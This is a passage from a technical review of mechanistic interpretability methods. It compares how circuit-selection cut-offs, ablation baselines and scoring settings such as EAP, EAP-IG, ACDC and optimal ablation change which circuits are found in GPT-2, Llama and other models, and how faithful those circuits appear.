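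They report that greedy search gave more faithful circuits than taking the top *n* edges, but it could not make up for poor scores. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the EAP circuits with 100 and 200 edges contained no complete path, so pruning removed every edge. Of 1,000 edges selected with EAP, 807 remained after pruning, compared with 916 for EAP-IG and 970 for EAP-IG with KL divergence. EAP lost more edges because it ranked the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP too low, and many components depended on that edge. Two circuits selected with the same number of edges can therefore differ by more than 150 edges after pruning.

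Makou and colleagues chose ACDC partly because the edges with the top EAP-IG scores may not form a connected circuit. In their three largest models, circuits made of these edges recovered only 2 to 15 percent of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99 percent. But their comparison changes the scores as well as the selection rule, since ACDC measures each edge's effect after earlier deletions and EAP-IG does not. A greedy search using the same EAP-IG scores would show how much of the gap comes from disconnected edges.

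### Ninety percent of which total?

A cumulative rule keeps the top components until their scores reach a set share of the total, often 90 percent. If $\kappa_u$ is the signed score of component *u*, researchers can calculate the total in three ways:

$$N = \sum_u \kappa_u, \qquad P = \sum_u \max(\kappa_u, 0), \qquad A = \sum_u \lvert \kappa_u \rvert.$$

*N* is the sum of all the scores, *P* is the sum of the positive scores only, and *A* is the sum of the scores' magnitudes. In general $A = 2P - N$, which gives 30 − 5 = 25 in the example. If no scores are negative, all three totals are equal. The more the scores cancel, the smaller *N* becomes relative to *P* and *A*, and the fewer components it takes to reach 90 percent of *N*.

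*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) compares the three totals on the same 115 predictions. Oskin trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and divided it into 46,080 components. Each component is either an MLP neuron or an attention channel, which is one of the 64 dimensions of a head's output. A component's score is its direct contribution to the logit of the predicted token. The model gave each of the 115 predictions a probability of at least 0.3.

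| Total | Median number of components for 90 percent | Share of all components |
|---|---|---|
| Net | 53 | 0.1% |
| Positive | 11,974 | 26% |
| Absolute | 23,971 | 52% |

The gap is so large because negative contributions typically totaled 20 times the net, which puts the positive contributions at about 21 times the net and the absolute total at about 41 times. Ninety percent of the net is therefore only about 4 percent of the positive total and 2 percent of the absolute total.

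Twelve models from other developers showed the same pattern. In the released version of GPT-2 small, it took 81 components to reach 90 percent of the net total and 21,390 to reach 90 percent of the absolute total. For Mistral 7B, the counts were 330 and 194,783. Across the twelve models, the second count was 106 to 1,102 times the first.

Changing the percentage affects the circuit's size much less than changing the total it is taken of. In five of the models Oskin trained, a cut-off of 80 percent of the net gave 18 to 25 percent fewer components than a cut-off of 90 percent, and 99 percent gave 16 to 25 percent more. Going from 90 to 99 percent adds only a little net contribution, and plenty of positive components remain to supply it.

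The size of the units also affects the count. When Oskin counted each attention head as one component instead of 64, the median for the net total fell from 53 to 24. Confident predictions took fewer components than uncertain ones, so the counts also depend on which predictions a study includes.

### Testing the rankings

Oskin argues for the net total partly by using a specificity test, which checks whether removing the top-ranked components affects the predicted token's logit more than the other logits. The test divides the drop in the predicted token's logit by the average absolute change in all other logits.

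| Components ranked by | Top 4 removed | Top 16 removed | Top 64 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contribution | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Absolute contribution | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Size of activation | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The signed ranking does best at every size, but the test is biased towards it. A ranking scores better only when removing its components lowers the logit, and removing a strong negative component usually raises it. A ranking that correctly identified strong components of both signs would therefore score worse than one that identified only the positive ones.

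The test of removing the top 4, 16 or 64 components also can't show which total to use, because both cut-offs follow the same signed ranking. A researcher going down that ranking reaches 90 percent of the net after 53 components and 90 percent of the positive total after 11,974.

### What the small count leaves out

A net total determines when to stop adding components, but not which contributions cancel each other. In the eight-component example, the net total of 5 equals the strongest component's score, but it also equals 4 + 1 or 3 + 2. Starting with the largest score gives the shortest list, but doesn't show that the strongest component produced the result while the others cancelled out.

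The same applies to the 53 components in Oskin's model, which supply only about 4 percent of all positive contributions. The count excludes the other 96 percent and all negative contributions. Oskin regards most of this remainder as general upkeep, such as moving information between layers and keeping the residual stream organised.

To support this view, Oskin compared the negative contributions to different tokens at the same position. For the losing token, which the model had confidently predicted in a similar context but did not choose here, the negative contributions came to 0.96 times the positive ones. The ratio was 0.97 for another plausible token and 1.02 for a random one. In the released GPT-2 small, removing the eight strongest negative contributors raised the logit of the losing token by 1.6 and that of another plausible token by 1.8. The negative contributions therefore do not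 seem to be specific to the losing token.

However, this comparison could miss the kind of copy suppression that McDougall and colleagues found in head 10.7. If both plausible tokens already occur in the passage, such a head can suppress both, so comparing them shows little difference. A researcher studying such a head would want it in the circuit, but a cut-off at 90 percent of the net excludes it whenever its contribution is negative.

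Oskin's scores cover only what a component writes directly to the output, so a component gets no credit for information that later components use. Oskin also traced the main inputs of each selected neuron, then the inputs of those neurons, and so on. After six levels, the median set had grown from 53 components to 736, or 1.6 percent of the model. This larger set is still incomplete, because the tracing stopped at attention channels and did not follow information back to earlier token positions.

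A cut-off at 90 percent of the net contribution also doesn't capture 90 percent of the effect on the model. Removing the top 4, 16 or 64 contributors lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42 to 50 percent of the sum of their contributions. The remaining components partly compensated for the loss, much as heads in GPT-2 do on the IOI task.

The top contributors also usually can't produce the prediction by themselves. Oskin searched for small sets of components that still gave the same token when every other component at that position was set to zero. The median set had eight components. The same number of top contributors gave that token in only 7 percent of cases, and random sets never did. The comparison favors the searched sets, because the search keeps adjusting them until they give the token. Still, the result shows that a high direct contribution is a poor predictor of which components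 can work alone. Many top contributors depend on earlier components that this test switches off.

A cut-off set at 90 percent of the net total can also fail. In one of the five successfully trained copies of the model, four attention channels wrote nearly the same large values at every position. These values dominated the sum, and the number of components needed to reach the cut-off fell to one or two. In a test on pairs of similar contexts, the net total was negative in 39 percent of cases, so the cut-off was meaningless there. After Oskin subtracted each component's average output, the count rose to 94.

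### Applying the rule layer by layer

Signed totals are even less stable when researchers use them to trace a prediction back through the network, choosing at each component the inputs that account for most of its activity. Suppose a neuron receives inputs of 3, −2 and −0.9. Dividing each by the net of 0.1 gives signed shares of 30, −20 and −9. If the last input changes to −1.1, the net becomes −0.1 and all the shares change sign. If it is −1, the net is zero and the shares are undefined. Multiplying shares over several layers makes the problem worse, since two shares of 30 in a row give 900.

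This is common in real networks. In Oskin's main model, a third of the components traced had a zero or negative net input, so they had no signed count. In a variant with a different activation function, more than half had no signed count.

Where the count existed, about a dozen inputs were enough to reach 90 percent of the net, compared with many thousands for the absolute total. Oskin puts the ratio of these counts at about 1,000 and contrasts it with about 20 at the output. But the figure of 20 is the ratio of the negative contributions to the net. The ratio of counts at the output is 452, so the inside of the network differs from the output much less than Oskin suggests.

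Attribution graphs avoid unstable shares by using absolute values. These graphs show how features inside a model influence each other and the output on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced them and divides the absolute value of each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same feature. In the example, the shares are 0.51, 0.34 and 0.15, and they barely change when the last input moves from −0.9 to −1.1. To find a feature's influence on the output, the method multiplies the shares along each path from the feature to the output and adds up the results. It then keeps the most influential features until they account for a set fraction of the total influence.

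No share can exceed 1, so the products remain stable over many layers, but opposing effects no longer cancel. If a feature raises a logit by 5 along one path and lowers it by 5 along another, both paths add to its influence, although its total effect is zero. Keeping such a feature makes sense for tracing how a model combines evidence for and against an answer. It is a drawback if the aim is the shortest explanation of the final logit, because the graph will contain many features that make no net difference.

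### Moving the cut-off

Researchers can check how much a result depends on the cut-off by changing it slightly. Makou and colleagues ran ACDC with 11 tolerances between 0.01 and 0.000001, each about 2.5 times the next. They looked for tolerances that no other tolerance beat on both circuit size and KL divergence. There were usually several, so they still had to choose one for each model.

Moving one step up or down from the chosen tolerance changed the circuit's size by a factor of about two to three, roughly the same factor as the change in tolerance. Transfer efficiency, which measures how well a circuit found with words of one frequency works on words of another, changed by at most 5.5 percentage points. This supports the paper's conclusion that the circuits transfer well, but it does not show that they stay equally close to the full model's output as the tolerance changes.

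If one circuit is twice as large as another, their Jaccard index can be at most 0.5, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. If it is three times as large, the limit is 0.33. A modest change in tolerance can therefore produce circuits that look quite different but perform almost equally well on this test.

Another approach is to choose the smallest circuit that reaches a target faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues used a target of at least 85 percent when they compared circuits for different tasks. This ties the cut-off to the model's behaviour instead of an arbitrary score. But a larger circuit is not always more faithful, so a circuit can meet the target at one size and miss it at the next size up. In the magnitude ranking discussed earlier, adding a strong harmful edge lowered faithfulness from 1.0 to 0.2.

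Oskin found a similar pattern when removing components in order of their contribution. On 11 to 28 percent of predictions, removing a certain number changed the predicted token, but removing more brought it back. Binary search, a common shortcut that tests a middle size and then keeps halving the range, assumes that this never happens. It found the true minimum on 84 to 100 percent of predictions, depending on the model, and in one case overshot it by 25 components. Testing every size takes longer but avoids this error. Measuring faithfulness at many sizes, as Mueller and colleagues do for CPR and CMD, also shows where faithfulness dips.

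## How does the baseline change the circuit?

When researchers remove a component from a transformer, they have to replace its output with another value, called the baseline, because later components still need an input there. The baseline determines what the model loses. Six kinds of baseline are common.

| Baseline | What replaces the activation | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Everything the component writes, including what it writes on every prompt |
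| Mean | The component's average activation over a dataset | Whatever varies within that dataset |
| Corrupted prompt | Its activation on the matched corrupted prompt | Whatever differs between the two prompts |
| Random prompt | Its activation on another prompt from the dataset | Whatever is specific to this prompt, but another prompt's information comes in |
| Noise | Its activation after researchers add random numbers to the embeddings of key words | The identity of those words, at least in part |
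| Fitted constant | The fixed vector that keeps the model's output closest to the original | Whatever is specific to this prompt, with as little other damage as possible |

Suppose three components each write one number, and the task metric is the sum of the three.

| Component | On the clean prompt | On the corrupted prompt | Average on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Q | 3 | −3 | 0 |
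| R | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The effect of removing a component is its clean value minus the baseline. If a researcher keeps the two components with the largest effects, the four baselines below give three different circuits.

| Baseline | P | Q | R | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6 | 3 | 5 | P, R |
| Mean over ordinary text | 5 | 3 | 1 | P, Q |
| Mean over the clean and corrupted prompts | 0 | 3 | 2 | Q, R |
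| Corrupted prompt | 0 | 6 | 4 | Q, R |

P might be a component that makes any name likely as the next word. GPT-2 needs something like it to do IOI, but P writes the same value whichever name is correct. P therefore appears important only under a baseline that removes what all the task's prompts have in common.

A mean can also be a value that the component never produces. Suppose a component writes 0 on half the prompts and 6 on the other half, and a later component passes on only the amount above 4. If we replace the first component's output with its value from a random prompt, the later component passes on 0 or 2, an average of 1, but if we replace it with the mean of 3, the later component always passes on 0. The two baselines agree on average only if everything downstream is linear.

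### One name or every name

The corrupted IOI prompts described earlier also test different abilities. Hanna and colleagues replaced only the second "John", whereas Wang and colleagues replaced all the names.

Information in GPT-2 flows only from earlier words to later ones. If only the second "John" changes, every activation before it is identical in the clean and corrupted runs, so all components score zero at those positions. Only heads that detect the repetition, carry this information to the end of the sentence, or use it there to favour "Mary" can get nonzero scores. If all the names change, activations differ from the first name onwards, so heads that record which names occurred can also get nonzero scores. The manual IOI circuit includes heads that do this at the word after the first "John", and they cannot be found there by replacing only the second "John".

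Replacing one name tests whether the model can choose between two names that both remain in the sentence. Replacing every name also tests whether it can identify which names were there. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" differs from both because it adds evidence for "John" to the corrupted prompt instead of only removing the evidence for "Mary".

The usual label for these prompts, "ABC", is ambiguous. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) uses it for prompts in which all three names are new, while Mueller and colleagues use it for prompts that keep the first two names and change only the repeated one.

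### The score and the test

Most studies use a baseline twice, first to score edges and then to test the finished circuit. The baseline used for scoring determines which edges look important and so which circuit the researchers find. In EAP, it is the value $z'_u$ that they compare with the clean activation. The baseline used for testing is the value they give to everything outside the circuit, and it determines how good the circuit looks.

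The three circuits from the example show what happens when the two baselines differ. Faithfulness here is 0 when the baseline replaces all three components and 1 for the full model.

| Circuit | Baseline in the score | Faithfulness, tested with zeros | Faithfulness, tested with corrupted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, R | Zero | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| P, Q | Mean over ordinary text | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Q, R | Corrupted prompt | 0.57 | 1.00 |

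Each circuit does best when tested with the baseline used to find it, whether that is zeros or corrupted values. A researcher who compares two scoring methods using only one test may therefore be measuring how well each method matches that test.

### Three published circuits under new tests

Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. The studies differed in six ways:

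- the size of the parts, from whole layers to single neurons
- whether researchers replaced a component's whole output, single edges or complete paths through the network
- the baseline
- whether they treated token positions separately
- whether they corrupted a clean run or restored a corrupted one
- whether they did this to the circuit or to everything outside it

The last two choices can make similar tests differ. We can test whether a circuit is sufficient either by restoring it in a corrupted run or by corrupting everything outside it in a clean run. But when we restore it, clean information can also travel through edges outside the circuit.

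The team then retested the manual IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had replaced each head's output with its mean over prompts with new names at every token position where the circuit did not include that head. The circuit kept 87 percent of the model's logit difference. When the team changed one detail of this method at a time, some changes raised the figure and others lowered it.

| Change to the test | Result |
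|---|---|
| Replace edges instead of whole heads | Well over 100 percent |
| Use values from single prompts instead of a mean | Lower |
| Replace activations at every token position | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more prompts | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

A short methods section could easily omit the settings in the third and fourth rows of that table. Wang and colleagues computed their means from about seven prompts per sentence template. An average over so few prompts probably still contains traces of particular names, which would push the model towards wrong answers.

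The scores behind the 87 percent also vary widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. This happens when the full model's logits for the two names are almost equal. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit scores 20,000 percent.

Two other circuits were just as sensitive. One is in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation. The original study replaced whole heads. When Miller and colleagues replaced edges instead, the circuit performed far better with mean values than with values from corrupted prompts. Its performance dropped sharply when they kept it only at the token positions specified in the original study, so the model seems to do important computation at other positions too.

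The third circuit helps Pythia 2.8B recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When the team replaced all of the model's activations with means, the model chose the right sport about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they used values from a corrupted prompt instead, both the fully replaced model and the circuit had 0 percent accuracy. The corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so these values supplied a wrong answer. The original study looked for where the model recalls the fact and did not propose a complete circuit, so this result doesn't refute it.

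### When the correct circuit is known

These tests don't show whether one baseline reveals the true circuit and the others distort it. Miller and colleagues examined this with tiny transformers whose weights come from a written program, so researchers know exactly what each part does. One model calculates, at each position, the share of characters so far that are the letter x.

One edge in this model carries only position information, which is the same in every input. Replacing the edge's value with its value from another input therefore changes nothing, and the edge is left out of the circuit. If the baseline is zero instead, the edge is included, because zeroing it removes the position information and breaks the program.

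An earlier evaluation of three discovery methods used zeros as the baseline when defining the correct circuit, but the methods used values from other inputs. None of them recovered the circuit completely. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit using the same baseline as the methods, and adapted two of the methods to score edges instead of whole components. All three then recovered it perfectly. The apparent errors had come from the mismatch between the methods and the definition of the correct circuit. Even with complete knowledge of the model, researchers would have had to choose a baseline to determine which circuit was correct.

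### A circuit that reverses under zeros

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues introduced CircuitKIT, a library that runs two of these tests side by side, in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (July 2026). The patching test sets everything outside the circuit to its value from the corrupted prompt, while the ablation test, as they ran it, sets everything outside the circuit to zero. These are their results for IOI in GPT-2 small.

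| Discovery method | Patching test | Zero test |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| EAP-GP, which follows a different path between the prompts | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| CD-T, which tracks contributions without gradients | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| IBCircuit, which learns what to keep | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 |

The three EAP variants are indistinguishable under the patching test but widely separated under the zero test, where CD-T ranks first. The two tests also disagree across models. With EAP-IG on IOI, six models scored between 0.91 and 1.00 under the patching test, but between 0.24 (Gemma-2-2B) and 1.00 (Phi-2) under the zero test.

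The most extreme IOI result came from Llama-3.2-1B, where Seth and colleagues used EAP to score individual neurons and attention channels. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.89 under patching and −0.35 under zeros. Under zeros, its logit difference was −0.57, compared with 1.69 for the full model, so on average it gave the wrong name the higher logit. Many tools limit faithfulness to between 0 and 1, which would have turned −0.35 into 0 and made the circuit look as if it favoured neither name.

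This circuit contained 70 percent of the model's units, so the reversal came from setting the other 30 percent to zero. Patching those units had little effect, so they may have little to do with choosing between names. Setting them to zero also removes what they contribute on every prompt, which the rest of the network may rely on. EAP-IG circuits of the same size scored 1.00 under patching and 0.24 under zeros, so the score also depends on which units are in the circuit. Each result comes from a single run.

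A circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct showed an even larger reversal. It recovered 85 percent of the gap between harmful and harmless requests under patching but scored −2.61 under zero ablation, where the model leaned towards complying with harmful requests. The size of these negative scores is hard to interpret because CircuitKIT uses the corrupted run as the zero point for both tests. A model with every component set to zero may not score 0 on this scale, so a negative score doesn't prove that a circuit is worse than no circuit.

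### Noise instead of another name

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting the same word: swapping it for a similar word and adding random noise to its embedding. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, and changing its strength can also change the circuit. They then restored clean activations one component at a time and counted an attention head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average.

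For IOI, they compared the detected heads with five groups in the manual circuit. Duplicate token heads and induction heads detect that "John" is repeated, and S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from it. The other two groups are the name movers and negative name movers described earlier. The table shows the results with the probability of the right name as the task metric.

| Group | Found with a swapped name | Found with noise |
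|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Duplicate token heads | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-inhibition heads | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Negative name movers | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Induction heads | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

With the logit difference, the two methods differed only in the duplicate token heads. Both missed two of the three name movers.

Noise also changed the sign of head 0.10's score. The head normally helps by detecting the repeated name, but under noise it appeared to hurt performance. Zhang and Nanda found that its usual attention to the first "John" largely disappeared in the noisy runs. The head is in the first layer and receives the noisy embedding directly, so the noise may have broken the mechanism they wanted to measure. A signed ranking based on these scores would place this helpful head near the bottom.

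The difference was also large for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" call for a stored fact. Noise produced a clear peak in importance around the MLP in layer 16, two to five times higher than with swapped subjects. But on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swaps produced the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps because they keep the input similar to what the model normally processes.

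### Fitting the baseline

Swapping a word in the prompt keeps the input realistic, but replacing some of a run's activations with those from another prompt can still give the model false information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, which is the loss of information about the current prompt. Spoofing may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or leave it with contradictory signals that never occurred in training. Li and Janson want importance scores to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible.

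Their solution, optimal ablation, replaces a component with the constant that does the least damage on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(M_a(x),\, M(x)\bigr).$$

Here $M(x)$ is the full model's output on prompt *x*, $M_a(x)$ is its output with the component fixed at *a*, $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between these two outputs, and *D* is the dataset. Researchers find $a^*$ by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

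The optimal constant gives the lowest average loss of any baseline that ignores the current prompt. Zeros and means are also constants, so they can at best equal it. Using a value from a random prompt amounts to picking a constant at random, and the average loss over many constants can't be lower than the loss of the best one. This argument doesn't cover values from matched corrupted prompts, because they depend on the current prompt. In IOI, for example, a corrupted prompt that changes only one name still contains "Mary".

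Li and Janson measured how much smaller the damage was for single heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on IOI.

| Baseline | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of loss under this baseline (median) | Rank correlation with corrupted-prompt scores |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over corrupted prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Corrupted prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
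| Fitted constant | 100% | 0.907 |

By this measure, about 89 percent of the typical damage from a zero baseline is spoofing. Corrupted prompts with all names replaced come close to the optimum and give a similar ranking of components.

The team also searched for the best IOI circuits under each baseline. For circuits with 1,000 edges, the loss under optimal ablation was 32 percent lower than with corrupted prompts, 62 percent lower than with means, and 88 percent lower than with random prompts. Each search used the same baseline to find circuits and to test them, so these figures reflect both effects.

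Li and Janson also argue that optimal ablation evaluates manually found circuits more fairly. With its fitted constants, the best IOI circuit of the same size as the manual one had a loss only 29 percent lower. Under the other baselines, circuits smaller than the manual one had losses 84 to 85 percent lower. This supports optimal ablation only if the manual circuit is nearly the best for its size.

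A low loss may also come partly from the baseline, because the constants adapted to the circuit during these searches. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLPs, so each search fitted well over ten thousand numbers to one task. The constants can't carry information about which name is right, but they can supply everything that stays the same across IOI prompts, including the information that a name comes next.

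### Three scores and one test

In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues computed EAP scores using means, corrupted prompts or fitted constants as the baseline, then tested all the resulting circuits with corrupted prompts. Lower CMD and higher CPR are better.

| Model and task | Metric | Mean | Corrupted prompt | Fitted constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | CMD | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
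| Qwen-2.5, IOI | CMD | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | CMD | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| GPT-2, IOI | CPR | 0.29 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | CPR | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | CPR | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.29 |

Corrupted prompts are usually the best baseline, which Mueller and colleagues expected because the attribution score then uses the same baseline as the test. The exceptions are CPR results on IOI. For Qwen-2.5, circuits found with corrupted prompts do no better than random circuits (0.28). For Llama-3.1, they score 0.85, compared with 0.98 for circuits found with mean activations.

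One comparison in the benchmark avoids this advantage. The team trained a small model to perform IOI with a circuit they had specified in advance, then checked how well each set of scores ranked the circuit's edges above the others. Means scored 0.78, fitted constants 0.77 and corrupted prompts 0.73, where 1 is perfect and random scores reached 0.44. Corrupted prompts no longer lead in this comparison, though the differences are small and come from a single model.

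The benchmark only partly tests optimal ablation. Mueller and colleagues fitted each component's constant separately, because fitting the constants and circuit together would have taken too much computation. They also fitted the constants to task performance, whereas Li and Janson fitted them to the model's full output. Fitting to task performance can favour a constant that improves the model's answers even if it changes the model's behaviour.

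### Two kinds of mean

Dahiya and Blondin's 2026 study of Pythia models during training, described earlier, uses two baselines that a short summary could both call "the mean", but the scores computed with each measure different things.

To test whether a group of heads copied the wrong name early in training, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output with its average at the last word of prompts in which no name was repeated. These prompts shared no names or templates with the test prompts. The replacement keeps what the heads normally write at that position and removes their response to the particular sentence. Dahiya and Blondin did not use values from a single prompt because those values could have introduced a competing name. Any improvement might then have come from the new name instead of from removing the harmful copying.

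In the search for the head that suppresses the repeated name in the finished model, the baseline was each head's mean activation over all prompts and token positions in a block of prompts sharing a template. This mean combines activations at the last word with those at positions where the head may do something else or nothing. Replacing a head's activation with this mean measures how much the model depends on the head, including anything the head always does at the last word. In the 160M model, replacing the suppressing head's activation this way lowered the logit difference by 2.66.

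In another experiment from the same study, the baseline hardly mattered. The team replaced the whole residual stream at the second "John" with either random vectors of the same length as the original activations or values from a matched prompt, and both produced the same reversal during training. Their effects on the logit difference were about 0.03 apart early in training and less than 0.01 apart at the end. Destroying all the information at one position is a cruder intervention than replacing a single edge, but agreement between two such different baselines is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on what either one introduced.

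### Is one baseline best?

Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation is the right way to measure importance. They reason that if two baselines both remove all information about the prompt and one does more harm, the extra harm can't come from the missing information. Miller and colleagues argue instead that the baseline is part of the task. In their view, a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name should use zeros, and one who takes that mechanism for granted should use means over IOI prompts.

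The mathematical result doesn't settle this dispute, because it holds only for a given dataset and loss. In the example with three components, P writes 6 on every task prompt, so its fitted constant is 6 and removing it does no damage. This is the right answer if researchers are studying how the model chooses between names, but not if they are studying how it performs the whole task. Fitting the constant on ordinary text would give P a different score. Optimal ablation is therefore a strong choice for measuring lost information, but only after researchers have decided which information counts.

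Mueller and colleagues note that corrupted prompts have another advantage, since they give each component only values it would actually produce. However, the combination of values across components may be one that no prompt would produce. Each clean prompt also needs a suitable corrupted partner, which is easy to find for sentences with interchangeable names but much harder to find for open-ended text.

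The intended use sometimes suggests which baseline to use. Pruning removes components, so zeros imitate it more closely than values from another prompt do. Seth and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using ten ways of ranking its parts and tested it on yes-or-no questions. Rankings with higher patching scores tended to preserve less accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.78), although the direction varied between tasks. When they instead stored most of the model's weights at lower precision, scores from the zero test predicted how much accuracy remained (0.73), while patching scores did not reliably predict it (0.23).

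## How far apart are circuits found with different settings, and how much of that is estimation error?

Two circuits for the same task can differ because researchers chose different settings or because the attribution scores are imprecise. Méloux and colleagues tested both possibilities by varying the settings and the prompts separately. They used EAP-IG and related methods on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement.

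Their selection rule produces very small circuits. They rank edges by magnitude, start a greedy search with 30 edges, and add more, up to 2,000, only if no path leads from the input to the output. The search stops at the first connected circuit, whether or not that circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

### The same settings with different prompts

The team first kept the settings fixed and varied the prompts by drawing 100 bootstrap samples from an existing dataset, generating new datasets, and rephrasing the prompts. The table shows the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits, and the circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which a circuit and the full model give different answers. The last two columns cover only the five combinations of model and task that appear in all three tests.

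| Change in prompts | Jaccard index | Circuit error | Jaccard index, same five | Circuit error, same five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The published average error for paraphrasing is misleadingly low because it leaves out the agreement prompts, which the team did not paraphrase and on which both Llama models have high circuit error. When compared on the same five combinations, paraphrases and new datasets give almost the same error.

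Two circuits of the same size with an index of 0.561 share 72 percent of their edges. Individual results range from 0.33 for Llama-Instruct on Greater-Than to 1.00 for GPT-2 on agreement. The 1.00 is not very informative because that circuit has only one edge, which must run straight from the token embeddings to the logits. Excluding that result lowers the bootstrap average to 0.50.

Bootstrap samples give less stable circuits than new datasets do, which is surprising because averages over bootstrap samples should vary about as much as averages over fresh samples of the same size. The data may explain the gap. Méloux and colleagues took existing IOI prompts from Hanna and colleagues but generated new ones with the code of Wang and colleagues. For the base Llama model, circuit error on IOI is 0.66 with bootstrap samples and 0.15 with new datasets, and a different way of sampling would hardly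 cause such a large change. Méloux and colleagues see the low bootstrap index as a critical weakness of EAP-IG, but part of it may be specific to the existing prompts.

The average can also describe individual pairs poorly. For the base Llama model on IOI, the bootstrap index averages 0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.33. This spread is wider than if every value between 0 and 1 were equally likely, so many pairs of circuits must be either nearly identical or almost entirely different.

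### Seven settings

Next, the team kept the prompts fixed and changed the settings. They combined scores by sum or by median and used three baselines: corrupted prompts, a mean, and a separate mean for each token position. Besides EAP and EAP-IG, they tried a version of EAP-IG that blends activations inside the network instead of the embeddings, and a simpler method that uses only the clean and corrupted runs. The results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct follow.

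| Scoring method | Combined by | Baseline | Greater-Than: edges | Jaccard | IOI: edges | Jaccard | Agreement: edges | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | sum | corrupted prompt | 23 | 0.417 | 3 | 0.286 | 18 | 0.536 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | sum | corrupted prompt | 17 | 0.098 | 12 | 0.125 | 24 | 0.531 |
| EAP-IG | median | corrupted prompt | 10 | 0.086 | 6 | 1.000 | 21 | 0.840 |
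| EAP-IG | sum | mean | 28 | 1.000 | 7 | 0.182 | 24 | 0.960 |
| EAP-IG | sum | mean per position | 33 | 0.298 | 6 | 1.000 | 22 | 0.808 |
| EAP-IG | sum | corrupted prompt | 16 | 0.571 | 7 | 0.182 | 25 | 1.000 |
| Clean and corrupted runs only | sum | corrupted prompt | 16 | 0.419 | 9 | 0.071 | 16 | 0.577 |

Each index compares a circuit with what the paper calls the median circuit. I'll call it the reference circuit to avoid confusion with the median of scores. For each task, the reference circuit is one of the seven circuits in the table, so it scores 1.000 against itself.

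The lowest index on Greater-Than, 0.086, is between circuits that differ in two settings. One uses the median and corrupted prompts, while the reference circuit uses the sum and a mean baseline. Changing only the sum to the median, with corrupted prompts in both circuits, gives an index of at most 0.13. This limit follows from the circuit sizes. The 16-edge circuit found with the sum and corrupted prompts has an index of 0.571 with the 28-edge reference circuit, which is possible only if the reference circuit contains all 16 edges. The 10-edge circuit found with the median shares three edges with the reference circuit, so it shares at most three with the 16-edge circuit, and their index is at most 3/23. The same change from sum to median gives 0.182 on IOI and 0.840 on agreement.

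These circuits have so few edges that small differences change the index a lot. On IOI, the index is 0.182 because the two circuits, with six and seven edges, share two. If they shared three, it would be 0.30.

More seriously, these circuits barely seem to work. Circuit error is 0.69 to 0.82 on IOI and 0.73 to 0.76 on agreement. On Greater-Than, all five settings that use corrupted prompts as the baseline have an error of 0.20, although some of their circuits have little in common. On IOI, the same five settings all have an error of 0.69. Using a mean per position as the baseline instead raises the error to 0.41 on Greater-Than and 0.82 on IOI. Most likely, the circuits do almost nothing, so the error mainly reflects the baseline values in the rest of the network. The table therefore shows how much the top of the ranking changes, but not whether different settings lead to different working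 circuits.

### Changing one setting at a time

For four combinations of model and task with more than one edge, the reference circuit is the one found with EAP-IG, summed scores and corrupted prompts. Each of the first six rows below changes one part of this standard procedure, and the last row compares bootstrap samples without changing it.

| Change | Llama-Instruct, agreement | Llama, agreement | Llama, IOI | GPT-2, IOI |
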